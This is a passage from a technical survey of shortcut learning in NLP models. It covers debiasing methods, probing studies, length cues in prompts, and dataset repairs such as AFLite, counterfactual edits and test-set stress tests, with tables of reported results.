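Word overlap, which usually goes with entailment, is another shortcut. In 2019, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built a test called HANS to expose models that rely on it. Every hypothesis in HANS reuses words from its premise, but many don't follow from it, just as "the cat caught a mouse" doesn't entail "the mouse caught a cat". After ordinary training, BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, scores about 84% on MultiNLI but only 62% to 64% on HANS.

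In extractive question answering, a model answers a question by marking words in a given passage. Answers in SQuAD, the standard dataset, tend to be short, come early in the passage and appear near words from the question. If a question starts with "Who" and the passage names only one person, a model can also find the answer by looking for a name. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* notes that models can match human performance on examples where such shortcuts work, but generalise worse to examples where the shortcuts fail.

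### Training against a biased model

Many debiasing methods for these tasks use a deliberately biased model of the kind described earlier, often called a *bias-only model*. The simplest method, reweighting, multiplies each example's loss by 1 minus the probability that the bias-only model assigns to the correct label.

A second method, *product of experts*, combines the two models' predictions during training:

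p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

Here p is the main model's list of probabilities for the labels, and b is the bias-only model's. The formula multiplies the two probabilities for each label, then rescales the products to add up to one. Training adjusts the main model to make p̂ fit the training labels, usually while keeping the bias-only model fixed. At test time, only the main model makes predictions.

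Suppose the main model starts by giving each of three labels a probability of 1/3, while the bias-only model sees high word overlap and gives entailment 0.90 and the other labels 0.05 each. The combined probabilities are then also 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The gradient on the correct label's score has a size of 1 minus the combined probability of that label:

| Correct label | Ordinary training | Product of experts |
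|---|---|---|
| **Entailment** | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| **Contradiction** | 0.67 | 0.95 |

In ordinary training, the two examples affect the main model equally. With product of experts, the example that the shortcut gets wrong has 9.5 times as much influence as the other.

In the earlier example with two independent cues, the best predictor gave the core cue a log-odds weight of 2.20 and the shortcut a weight of 2.94. In the ideal case, the bias-only model already supplies the 2.94, so the main model minimises the loss by supplying only the 2.20. But if the bias-only model misses a second shortcut, the main model still learns it at full weight, and the first shortcut no longer hides it.

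*LearnedMixin*, which Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer introduced in 2019, is a version of product of experts that learns how much weight to give the bias-only model on each example. An extra penalty discourages it from ignoring that model. *Confidence regularisation* trains a teacher model in the ordinary way, makes the teacher's probabilities less confident on examples that the bias-only model gets right, and trains the main model to reproduce the adjusted probabilities. This method keeps more of the original accuracy because it doesn't discard the easy examples.

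### Correcting one cue in inference models

Liu and colleagues trained BERT on MultiNLI with a separate correction for each of three cues. The table gives percentage accuracy, with reweighting first and product of experts second. The two "hard" sets contain examples on which hypothesis-only cues tend to mislead, and one of these sets comes from SNLI, an older inference dataset. The length test adds irrelevant phrases such as "and true is true" to make the sentence lengths misleading.

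| Cue corrected | HANS | Hard SNLI | Hard MultiNLI | Length test | Ordinary MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 63.8 | 72.2 | 73.9 | 82.2 | 83.5 |
| **Word overlap** | 69.2 / 71.0 | 70.9 / 71.4 | 70.6 / 70.1 | 82.3 / 81.7 | 84.2 / 82.8 |
| **Hypothesis-only** | 65.7 / 63.8 | 72.6 / 71.8 | 74.7 / 73.0 | 81.6 / 81.1 | 84.3 / 83.3 |
| **Sentence length** | 56.9 / 59.5 | 72.6 / 72.3 | 75.2 / 73.3 | 82.6 / 82.7 | 80.3 / 80.9 |

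Correcting for overlap improved accuracy on HANS but lowered it on both hard sets, as we would expect if the model had replaced one shortcut with another. But the evidence is weak. The hard MultiNLI set has only about 370 examples, so a drop of 3.3 to 3.8 points is a difference of 12 to 14 examples. Correcting for length lowered accuracy on HANS by 4.3 to 6.9 points, but it also lowered ordinary accuracy by about three points, so some of the loss may reflect a weaker model. Scores on HANS also vary a lot between training runs, and these are medians of only three runs.

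The models corrected for overlap did about as well as before on the length test. If they had come to depend much more on sentence length, their accuracy there should have fallen.

Liu and colleagues also tried to correct all three cues at once. Multiplying the three sets of example weights gave 54.6% accuracy on HANS, well below the uncorrected model, and multiplying the three bias-only models' predictions into the main model's gave 61.5%. One likely reason is that the cues are related, so multiplying counts the same evidence more than once. Combining the outputs of three separately corrected models gave 72.5% on HANS without lowering scores on the other tests in the table.

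Debiasing can also cover several cues without specifying them. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) used a copy of BERT trained on only 2,000 examples as the bias-only model, because BERT tends to learn surface patterns first. To check this, they added a digit that usually matched the label to some hypotheses. Early in training, BERT was right on nearly all test examples where the digit matched the label and wrong on nearly all where it didn't.

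They compared this general correction with one aimed only at overlap, using confidence regularisation for both. The overlap correction scored slightly higher on HANS (69.1% compared with 67.7%). On four other inference datasets, the general correction raised accuracy every time, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. The overlap correction raised it by more than a point on two and lowered it by about half a point on the other two. Broader coverage probably helped, though most of the differences are small.

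Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Debiasing Masks*, found a larger side effect. They built a set of MultiNLI examples whose hypotheses contain negation words but are entailed by their premises, which is close to a flip group for negation. When they used a tiny version of BERT as the bias-only model, accuracy on HANS rose from 62.0% to 67.8%, but accuracy on the negation set fell from 78.5% to 72.4%. Ordinary accuracy fell only 1.4 points, so an overall decline in accuracy does not explain the whole drop. With an undertrained BERT as the bias-only model, accuracy on the negation set fell 3.7 points, but ordinary accuracy fell almost as much.

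The larger drop could come from more reliance on negation or from answering "entailment" less often, since that is the right answer for every example in the negation set. Utama and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that judged whether two questions were duplicates. Their general correction with reweighting raised the score on non-duplicates with many shared words from 17.6 to 69.9 but lowered the score on duplicates from 48.7 to 43.7. Comparing entailed examples with and without negation words would help separate the two explanations.

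### Seven cues in question answering

Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*, measured how each of three corrections affected a whole set of cues. For each cue, they divided the SQuAD validation questions into an easier and a harder group, such as questions with short and long answers. They drew 800 questions at random from each group, calculated the percentage that the model answered exactly right, and repeated this 100 times. Their measure, *prediction bias*, is the gap between the two ranges of results:

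prediction bias = 2.5th percentile for the easier group − 97.5th percentile for the harder group

This measure is deliberately conservative and counts only a gap that random sampling is unlikely to explain. For each cue, the researchers chose the threshold that produced the largest gap for ordinary BERT, such as an answer length of four words.

Some questions are harder for people too, so they also measured the gap for SQuAD's human annotators. The cues were:

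- *Answer length*: the number of words in the answer.
- *Word distance*: the number of words between the answer and the nearest question word.
- *Similarity*: how closely the vocabulary of the answer matches that of the question.
- *Named entities*: how many names in the passage are of the type the question asks for, such as people for a "Who" question.
- *Shared words*: how many words the question and passage have in common.
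- *Subject position*: where the answer comes relative to the question's subject.
- *Answer position*: which sentence of the passage contains the answer.

Mikula and colleagues corrected six of these cues in BERT, one at a time, leaving out answer position because it showed no gap. Alongside LearnedMixin and confidence regularisation, they tested simple resampling, which repeats examples from the smaller group until the two are equal. Each corrected score in the table comes from a separate model and gives the gap, in percentage points, for the cue that the correction targeted:

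| Cue | Annotators | Ordinary BERT | Resampling | LearnedMixin | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer length** | 13.6 | 12.5 | 6.9 | 0.9 | 11.2 |
| **Word distance** | 0.3 | 8.6 | 6.7 | 9.3 | 9.7 |
| **Similarity** | 0.6 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| **Named entities** | 0.7 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| **Shared words** | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| **Subject position** | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 0.2 |

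Only resampling narrowed the gap for every cue. LearnedMixin widened three of the gaps it was supposed to narrow, and confidence regularisation widened two. The researchers attribute this inconsistency to the two methods' sensitivity to the bias-only model.

A model can narrow the accuracy gap by doing worse on the easier group, so a smaller gap isn't always an improvement. LearnedMixin cut the answer-length gap by 11.6 points, but accuracy on long answers rose by only 1.4 points, so most of the change came from more mistakes on short answers. Resampling lowered accuracy on the harder group for four of the six cues.

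### Did reliance move to length or names?

Mikula and colleagues also measured how each of the 18 corrections changed the gaps for all seven cues. They call the results relative changes, but the numbers are differences in percentage points. For example, resampling for answer length is listed as −5.6 because the gap fell from 12.5 to 6.9. The table shows the changes for answer length and named entities, the two cues most often suggested as substitutes. "RS" is resampling, "LM" is LearnedMixin and "CR" is confidence regularisation.

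| Cue corrected | Length gap, RS | Length gap, LM | Length gap, CR | Entity gap, RS | Entity gap, LM | Entity gap, CR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer length** | −5.6 | −11.6 | −1.3 | +1.6 | −0.4 | +1.6 |
| **Word distance** | +0.5 | +0.5 | −1.8 | +1.3 | +1.6 | +2.2 |
| **Similarity** | −0.5 | +3.0 | −2.1 | +0.8 | −1.5 | +2.2 |
| **Named entities** | +0.8 | +1.7 | −0.8 | −0.9 | −2.5 | −0.1 |
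| **Shared words** | +0.5 | +4.5 | −1.8 | 0.0 | −1.3 | +2.0 |
| **Subject position** | +1.7 | +4.9 | −0.6 | +2.0 | +0.5 | +1.9 |

Correcting another cue with LearnedMixin always widened the answer-length gap, by up to 4.9 points. Doing so with confidence regularisation always narrowed the gap, while resampling widened it slightly in four cases out of five.

There is more evidence of a shift towards named entities. Correcting another cue widened the entity gap in 11 of 15 cases. Confidence regularisation widened it every time, by 1.6 to 2.2 points, a large change from a starting value of 2.5. LearnedMixin narrowed it in three of five cases.

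The gap for word distance increased most consistently, widening in 13 of the 15 cases where the correction targeted something else, while the gap for similarity narrowed in 12 of 15. Correcting one cue can therefore increase or reduce reliance on another.

For one selected correction per method, Mikula and colleagues report that the other gaps widened by an average of 0.31 points with confidence regularisation, 0.38 with resampling and 0.6 with LearnedMixin. The resampling and LearnedMixin figures match the published matrix, but its values for confidence regularisation average only 0.12. Across all corrections in the matrix, the average change in the untargeted gaps was about 0.6 points for LearnedMixin, 0.3 for resampling and almost exactly zero for confidence regularisation.

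These changes are small, and each comes from a single training run. Resampling the test questions accounts for chance in which questions were chosen but not in the training, so a second run could reverse many of the smaller changes. Ordinary BERT's answer-length gap was also slightly smaller than the annotators', so it may reflect only that long answers are harder to mark exactly. LearnedMixin also made the model worse overall. When it targeted subject position, accuracy on the harder group for that cue fell from 79.2% to 69.8%, and the same model's wider length gap could be part of this general decline.

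Together, the results support the claim that correcting one cue changes reliance on others, but not the claim that reliance generally moves to length. A shift towards named entities is more plausible, at least with confidence regularisation, but confirming it would require repeating the training.

### Better scores with more reliance on the cue

Researchers often judge a correction by its results on other datasets for the same task. Mikula and colleagues tested their corrected models on AdversarialQA, NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA. They used the F1 score, which gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the right one.

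Changes in the scores often did not match changes in the measured reliance. When confidence regularisation targeted word distance, the average score on the three datasets rose by 2.8 points, and the score on NaturalQuestions rose by 7.5. Yet the gap for word distance, which the method was meant to narrow, widened from 8.6 to 9.7 points. When the same method targeted shared words, the average score rose by 1.5 points, but that gap widened too. LearnedMixin narrowed the targeted gaps most on average but lowered the scores by an average of 5.3 points.

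Confidence regularisation improved the NaturalQuestions score by 3.9 to 7.5 points whichever cue it targeted, even when the gap for that cue hardly changed. The gain therefore probably comes from something all these models share, such as learning from a teacher's softened probabilities, rather than from removing a particular shortcut.

The datasets also share shortcuts. To show this, Mikula and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Large, a larger relative of BERT, separately on SQuAD and the other three datasets. They then measured the gaps of all four models on SQuAD:

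| Training data | Answer length | Word distance | Similarity | Named entities | Shared words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SQuAD** | 10.9 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| **AdversarialQA** | 12.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| **NaturalQuestions** | 8.2 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| **TriviaQA** | 43.2 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 4.5 |

The model trained on TriviaQA had larger gaps than the SQuAD model for all five cues, and the one trained on NaturalQuestions had a much larger gap for named entities. Training on AdversarialQA, whose annotators wrote questions to fool a trained model, produced smaller gaps than training on SQuAD for every cue except answer length, and that gap was still smaller than the annotators' gap. A better score on TriviaQA or NaturalQuestions is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped using these cues.

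### Cues that remain inside the model

A model can also stop making the errors a shortcut causes while still representing the cue internally. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) tested this with *probes*, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property of the input from the internal representation of an already trained model, without changing that model. One predicted whether all the words in the hypothesis also appeared in the premise. The paper used balanced data, so guessing would be right half the time.

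Accuracy alone can mislead, since a probe given enough examples may learn to extract information that is barely accessible. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore also measured how many bits it takes to transmit the correct answers to someone who has the representations and learns the probe along the way:

compression = bits needed without the representations / bits needed with them

A probe that learns to detect the property from few examples needs fewer bits and has a higher compression score. For word overlap on MultiNLI, the score was 1.9 for BERT before it learned the task, 3.2 after ordinary training, and between 3.6 and 4.9 for the eight debiased versions.

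The same debiased models did better than ordinary BERT on HANS. On high-overlap examples where the right answer was "not entailed", ordinary BERT scored 38.9%, with a standard deviation of 18.8 points over five training runs, while the debiased versions averaged between 53.2% and 75.3%. As the researchers strengthened one of the debiasing methods, information about overlap became steadily easier to extract from the model.

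The pattern had exceptions. On SNLI, two of the seven debiased models had lower compression for overlap than the ordinary model, even though both did better on HANS. Robustness and compression were positively correlated in six of the seven combinations of dataset and cue, and negatively correlated in the seventh. Each correlation covers only six to eight models, so the exact values mean little.

A probe can show that information about a cue is present and how easy it is to extract, but showing that the model relies on the cue would take an intervention like the marker swap on X-rays. A model may even need to detect overlap to avoid relying on it, for example by giving less weight to evidence of entailment when the sentences share all their words. Mendelson and Belinkov say that greater extractability isn't necessarily bad.

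The finding still matters if someone trains the model again. Tsoy and Konstantinov's work on images suggests that a model's last layer can rely on a shortcut only when earlier layers make it easy to use. If that also holds for text, a debiased model with an easily extracted cue could relearn the shortcut from new training data.

The probes give little evidence that the debiased models came to rely on sentence length instead. A probe for sentence length had an average compression of 2.24 on the debiased models and 1.49 on the ordinary one, but the standard deviation for the ordinary model was 1.2, which is too large for a useful comparison.

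### Length cues in prompts for larger models

Almost all these debiasing experiments used BERT, which is tiny by current standards, and adjusted its weights for a single task. Newer models may respond differently. In the tests by Mikula and colleagues, the average gap across the seven cues was 4.0 points for BERT and 2.8 for RoBERTa-Large. It was 2.3 for Flan-T5, almost the same as the annotators' 2.2. Flan-T5 had trained on more than 1,800 tasks, including SQuAD. T0 had also trained on many tasks, but SQuAD wasn't among them, and its average gap was 5.1.

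People often give a large language model a task by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which is called *in-context learning*. The model's weights don't change, but it can still pick up a shortcut from the examples. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, tested this for length in five models of 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3. Length is also a well-known shortcut in reward models, but they tested it on classification tasks, such as inference and judging whether two sentences are paraphrases.

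Schoch and Ji built prompts that normally contained 16 examples, the eight shortest with one label and the eight longest with the other. They divided the test examples into six groups by length. Accuracy was lower on test examples whose length differed from that of the prompt examples with the same label, as one would expect if the models had learned to predict the label from length. Fine-tuning the models on 200 examples chosen the same way produced a similar pattern.

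The effect generally began at about eight examples and grew stronger with more, up to 32, the largest number tested. In one dataset, it appeared when the average lengths for the two labels differed by only about three words. Larger models were not consistently more or less susceptible, although this comparison covered only one family of older models, from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. The main experiment is also close to a worst case because it used the most extreme lengths in the dataset. A random selection of examples would usually contain a much weaker cue.

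Prompts can also counter a length bias that a model already has. Schoch and Ji fine-tuned Llama 3 on data in which one label went with short inputs and the other with long ones, then prompted it with examples that reversed this pairing. The examples countered the bias without further training. This takes much less compute than retraining, but whoever writes the prompt must know which label the model associates with which length.

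None of this work on prompts tests whether correcting a length bias makes a model rely more on another cue. Grunenwald and colleagues' 2026 text experiments don't test this either, because they used a fixed language model and planted one type of shortcut at a time. To test it, researchers could repeat Mikula and colleagues' study on current models, with several training runs or sets of prompt examples for each correction and a flip group for each cue.

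## Removing shortcuts from datasets and benchmarks

If a shortcut stops predicting the label in the training data, a model can't improve its predictions on that data by using it. Some researchers have therefore balanced, filtered, edited or rewritten datasets instead of changing the model, but these repairs have usually missed some cues and sometimes created new ones.

### Words that shouldn't predict the label

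Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a strict standard for language datasets. In a *competency problem*, no single feature predicts the label on its own:

p(y | xᵢ) = 1 / (number of labels), for every feature xᵢ and label y

If the features are words, then "cat" and "not" must each appear equally often with every label. The reasoning is that meaning comes from how words combine, so getting answers from single words isn't evidence that a model understands language. By this standard, even "amazing" is a shortcut for judging whether a film review is positive, because the word can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. Gardner and colleagues accept that the word is useful to someone who only wants to sort ordinary reviews. The standard suits tests of language understanding better than it suits some training sets.

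People who write examples will rarely meet it. Suppose a writer draws examples from a perfectly balanced source with two labels, but discards a fraction r of the examples in which a certain word goes with the negative label. Among the remaining examples with that word, the positive share is 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.04, the share is 51%. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't bring it back to 50%, but does make the bias easier to detect:

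z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, p₀ is the share expected without bias, and z is the difference between the two shares in standard errors. With three labels, p₀ is 1/3. If a word has one label 34.3% of the time, one percentage point above p₀, z is about 2.1 after 10,000 occurrences and 15 after 500,000. SNLI, the older inference dataset, has about 28,000 distinct words. Correcting for testing that many words raises the significance threshold for z to about 5, which a one-point difference reaches at roughly 55,000 occurrences.

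When Gardner and colleagues ran this test on SNLI, they found a far larger number of biased words than earlier searches for the most lopsided words had found. The two words with the highest z for the neutral label were "for" and "to".

A cue can have a high z and still be of little use. Guessing the label from the word in the example above would beat chance by only one percentage point. To see whether models use high-z cues, the researchers took a model trained on SNLI and gave it single words as input. The probability it assigned to a label was on average 7.9 to 14.7 points higher, depending on the label, for the 50 words with the highest z than for the 50 with the lowest. But the high-z words include strong cues such as "nobody" as well as common words with slight biases, so the average doesn't show how much the slight biases matter. The researchers also point out that single words are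 very unnatural inputs.

### Balancing too little and too much

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing single words isn't enough to remove shortcuts. Their example is a training set of four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the set meets the standard of Gardner and colleagues. A model can still memorise the pairs, and will then call "not very good" positive because the phrase contains "very good".

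Balancing pairs as well would remove this shortcut, but it can also remove what the model is supposed to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate this with the XOR function, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Neither input alone predicts the answer, but the two together determine it. Balancing the pairs means adding each one again with the opposite answer, which leaves nothing to learn.

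The two examples have the same structure. In the four phrases, "not" reverses the meaning of the word after it, and balancing the pairs would remove that rule along with the memorised phrases. A designer cannot determine from counts of words and labels alone whether a pair is a shortcut or part of the core feature.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that some imperfect cues are worth keeping. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader who knows nothing else should assume so. Balancing a dataset to remove this pattern would remove a sensible default. They make an exception for social stereotypes, where they think designers have good reason to remove the default.

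"On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing: The Lost Battle Against Spurious Correlations" suggests three alternatives to balancing, including adding more examples of negation, sarcasm, metaphor and other contexts that change a word's usual meaning, and letting models decline to answer or ask for more information. In one example, a sentiment model labeled the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" positive with 99.99% confidence, apparently because of "great" and "surprise", even though the sentence doesn't reveal whether the writer liked the film.

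Schwartz and Stanovsky's third suggestion is to replace large training sets with a few examples or none, so that a model has less chance to learn a dataset's quirks. This has since become common practice, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. Schoch and Ji found that models can still pick up a length cue from a prompt, and Schwartz and Stanovsky themselves note that models may learn shortcuts in pre-training.

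### Filtering against a model

A dataset designer who can't list the shortcuts can use a model to look for them. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced *adversarial filtering* for this purpose. The dataset has 113,000 questions, each with a description of a video scene and four possible continuations. The correct continuation usually comes from the video's real caption. A language model wrote 1,023 candidates per scene for the wrong ones.

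The researchers repeatedly trained a classifier on a random part of the data to tell real endings from generated ones. The classifier combined four small models that used stylistic cues such as length and word choice. In the rest of the data, the researchers replaced generated endings that the classifier easily identified with ones it rated more likely to be real. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. People answered 88% of the final questions correctly, while the best models of the time answered less than 60% correctly.

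BERT soon reached 86%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, investigated why by training and testing it on altered versions of SWAG, where guessing would score 25%:

| Input to BERT | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| **Scene and endings** | 86.7% |
| **Endings only** | 74.8% |
| **Endings only, with their words shuffled** | 60.4% |

BERT could therefore answer most questions without the scene or the word order, using cues that the small models in the filter had missed. A better filter alone would not have been enough. When BERT itself was used as the filter, its accuracy on endings from SWAG's language model never fell below about 75%, because even the most convincing endings differed too much from human writing. With endings from GPT, a stronger language model, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%.

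HellaSwag was built using BERT and GPT, and BERT scored 47.3% on it, compared with 95.6% for people. Schwartz and Stanovsky report that later models reached 93% within a year or two. They describe the cycle as an arms race between datasets and models, in which larger models find ever subtler cues. Some of the improvement probably came from models getting better at the task itself, though, and the scores alone don't distinguish this from finding subtler cues.

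### How AFLite works

SWAG's method needs a supply of generated wrong answers. *WinoGrande* (2019), a dataset of commonsense puzzles, introduced a version called *AFLite* that instead removes examples from an existing dataset. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, describe the steps:

1. Train a model on a small part of the data, such as 10%. Use it to convert every other example into a list of numbers, then discard the part used for training.
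2. Split the remaining examples at random, train a simple classifier on one part, and predict the labels of the other. Repeat this with many random splits.
3. Score each example by how often the classifiers got it right when it was not in their training data.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number, as long as they reach a threshold.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until too few examples reach the threshold or the dataset shrinks to a chosen size.

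*Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023) studies how models judge the order of events. It uses 20 random samples and removes examples with scores above 0.8.

The repetition in step 5 matters because removing examples can reverse a cue. Suppose a cue matches a two-way label in 950 of 1,000 examples, and the first round removes 940 of those 950. The cue is now wrong in 50 of the remaining 60 examples, so a model can do well by predicting the opposite label. Another round can detect the reversed cue. In a test on SNLI, RoBERTa scored 62.6% after repeated filtering but 72.1% after a single round that kept the same number of examples.

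Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on SNLI before and after filtering, then tested it on the HANS examples that don't follow from their premises. The columns show three kinds of overlap, in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words in any order, an unbroken run of them, or a complete phrase:

| Training data | Any order | Unbroken run | Complete phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All 550,000 examples** | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
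| **Random 182,000** | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| **Filtered 182,000** | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

Filtering clearly reduced errors from word overlap, even though the algorithm was given no information about this cue. The benefits elsewhere were smaller. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, a network trained on a filtered 40% of ImageNet scored 10.4%, compared with 8.5% for a random 40% and 20.6% for the full dataset, so filtering made up for only a small part of the accuracy lost by training on less data.

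### What a filter misses and what it removes by mistake

AFLite removes an example only if its simple classifier can predict the label from the numbers produced in step 1. Examples with a cue that is hard to extract from those numbers get low scores and stay in the dataset. RoBERTa scored 92.6% on the original SNLI, 78.9% when Le Bras and colleagues filtered the dataset with an older, weaker model, and 62.6% when they filtered it with RoBERTa instead.

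Even the stronger filter did not fully remove a well-known shortcut, which is to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. A version of RoBERTa that received only the hypotheses scored 48.5% on the filtered data, down from 72.0% before filtering but still above the 33% expected from guessing, assuming the three labels remained about equally common.

The filter also doesn't distinguish examples that are predictable because of a shortcut from those that are predictable because the core feature is obvious. Human accuracy fell from 88.1% to 77.8% on the filtered data, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may have removed examples that were genuinely easy. Removing shortcuts therefore explains only part of a model's lower score on a filtered benchmark.

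Filtering can also change which words a model encounters. Gardner and colleagues examined SNLI data from a related filter and found far fewer biased words than in a random sample of the same size. But they warn that when a word nearly always goes with one label, as "nobody" does with contradiction, filtering could effectively remove it from the dataset. A model trained on the rest would have little chance to learn what the word means.

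### Training on the test set

Benchmarks can also contain shortcuts, and many recent ones have no separate training set in which to look for them. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose that designers search the test questions for shortcuts before releasing a benchmark. They study benchmarks that ask about images or videos, where a model should need to see the image or video to answer.

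Their *test-set stress test* divides the questions into five parts. A language model trains on the text and answers of four parts, without any pictures, then answers the fifth. After five rounds, every question has a score from a model that didn't train on it. Comparing these scores with the same model's scores before training separates what it already knew from what it learned from patterns in the benchmark. The table shows results for Qwen2-7B, a small open model:

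| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **VSI-Bench** (spatial questions about videos) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| **CV-Bench** (counting, position and depth in images) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| **MMStar** (questions chosen to require the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| **VideoMME** (general questions about videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| **MMMU** (academic questions with images) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

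The scores are averages out of 100, based on the probability of the right option for multiple-choice questions and closeness to the right number for numerical ones. The biggest gains came on the two benchmarks that generate questions from templates. The answer to more than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions is "2". In CV-Bench's depth questions, books are the closer object in 60 of 64 cases.

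MMMU shows why the comparison with the untrained model is useful. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without seeing the images, yet Qwen2-7B learned little from the other questions, gaining 5.4 points in plain accuracy. GPT-4o's success therefore probably came from knowledge it already had.

### Pruning the benchmark

Brown and colleagues adapted AFLite to remove the questions that the test flags, recalculating the scores after each batch. They also made a version of VSI-Bench with hand-written filters for each type of question. To compare the results, they used a video model fine-tuned on 10,000 similar questions and measured how much better it did with the video than without it:

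| Questions removed from VSI-Bench | Advantage from the video |
|---|---|
| **None** | 12.4 points |
| **54%, at random** | 12.2–12.4 points |
| **54%, by iterative pruning within each question type** | 14.1–14.7 points |
| **54%, by hand-written filters** | 16.7 points |

The random removals show that shrinking the benchmark doesn't by itself widen the gap between the scores with and without video. The hand-written filters lowered the model's score from 44.7 to 32.0 without video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it. The automated method worked less well, and a version that didn't prune within each question type barely beat random removal.

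MMMU served as a negative control, because pruning should do little where the test finds few learnable patterns. After the researchers removed 100 questions, another model's advantage from the images rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points, well within the range of 4.6 to 8.8 from 1,000 random removals. But this control is weak, because the same model's advantage also barely changed on the pruned VSI-Bench.

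Pruning also changed what VSI-Bench measures. The hand-written filters removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Brown and colleagues warn that pruning can create new patterns in the answers, but they didn't rerun their test on the pruned version to check. The choice of probe also strongly affects which questions are removed. The set removed using the language model and the set removed using a simpler statistical model shared only 68 of 1,132 questions. Neither probe can find shortcuts in the pictures, such as a watermark.

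### Editing examples to change their labels

Designers can also add examples that break the link between shortcut and label. In 2020 Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked crowd workers to edit texts just enough to change their labels. The result is *counterfactually augmented data*. For example, the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from a premise that describes two children eating pizza. Changing "eating" to "drinking" makes the hypothesis contradict the premise.

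Every word that the editors leave alone now appears once with each label, so it can't help a model tell the pair apart. This removes even shortcuts that nobody has identified, provided that the editors change only core features. But it also removes the signal from any core feature they leave alone. In the example, "three children" would also make the hypothesis wrong, yet training only on edits to the verb doesn't reward a model for learning about numbers.

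Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, analysed training on counterfactually edited examples with a linear model in which the core features and the shortcuts are equally informative overall. In this model, training with the edits gives a larger error than training without them if the edited features account for less than about 77% of the core features' strength, measured by the squared size of their class averages.

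They then trained RoBERTa on 1,400 inference examples at a time, using either ordinary SNLI data or pairs with one type of edit. The columns show accuracy on examples made with different types of edit:

| Training data | Inserted words | Replaced words | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary SNLI** | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| **Insertion edits** | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |
| **Phrase-replacement edits** | 76.4% | 77.1% | 66.8% |

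Training on insertions improved performance on insertions but reduced it on the other two types of edit. The benefits of replacing whole phrases, a broader kind of edit, transferred better. Accuracy on MultiNLI also rose when the researchers included more types of edit with the same number of examples.

Training on the crowd workers' edited examples did not beat training on ordinary data, apparently because the edits were not varied enough. With equal amounts of data, RoBERTa scored 70.0% on MultiNLI after training on edited examples and 73.8% after training on ordinary ones. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) similarly finds that adding edited examples has no advantage over adding the same amount of ordinary data.

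The edits also strengthened two shortcuts that one might expect them to weaken. Hypotheses with negation words were even more likely to be contradictions than in the original data, and pairs with high word overlap were even more likely to be entailments. Joshi and He tested models on MultiNLI examples that contained a negation but weren't contradictions. Accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary data and 55.7% after training on edited data. Both models scored below 10% on the part of HANS that tests word overlap, which is too low to show whether the edits increased reliance on that shortcut.

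Gardner and colleagues suggest changing the label in only about half of the edits. They prove that, under strong independence assumptions, this removes single-word cues from the edited examples. In edits to a set of yes-or-no questions, the label changed 43% of the time for the median word, and almost all the detectable cues disappeared. Edits to film reviews always changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many cues as the originals.

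Another option is to make larger edits. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) uses a language model to rewrite film reviews more freely. On most out-of-distribution sentiment tests, models did better with these rewrites added to their training data than with crowd workers' edits added. Automatic edits need careful checking, though, since many of the image edits that passed Alavi's automatic check hadn't made the intended change.

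### Writing questions to fool a model

In *adversarial data collection*, people try to write examples that a model gets wrong, testing each one on the model as they go. Researchers hope that the next model will learn to use better features from questions this one can't answer with its shortcuts.

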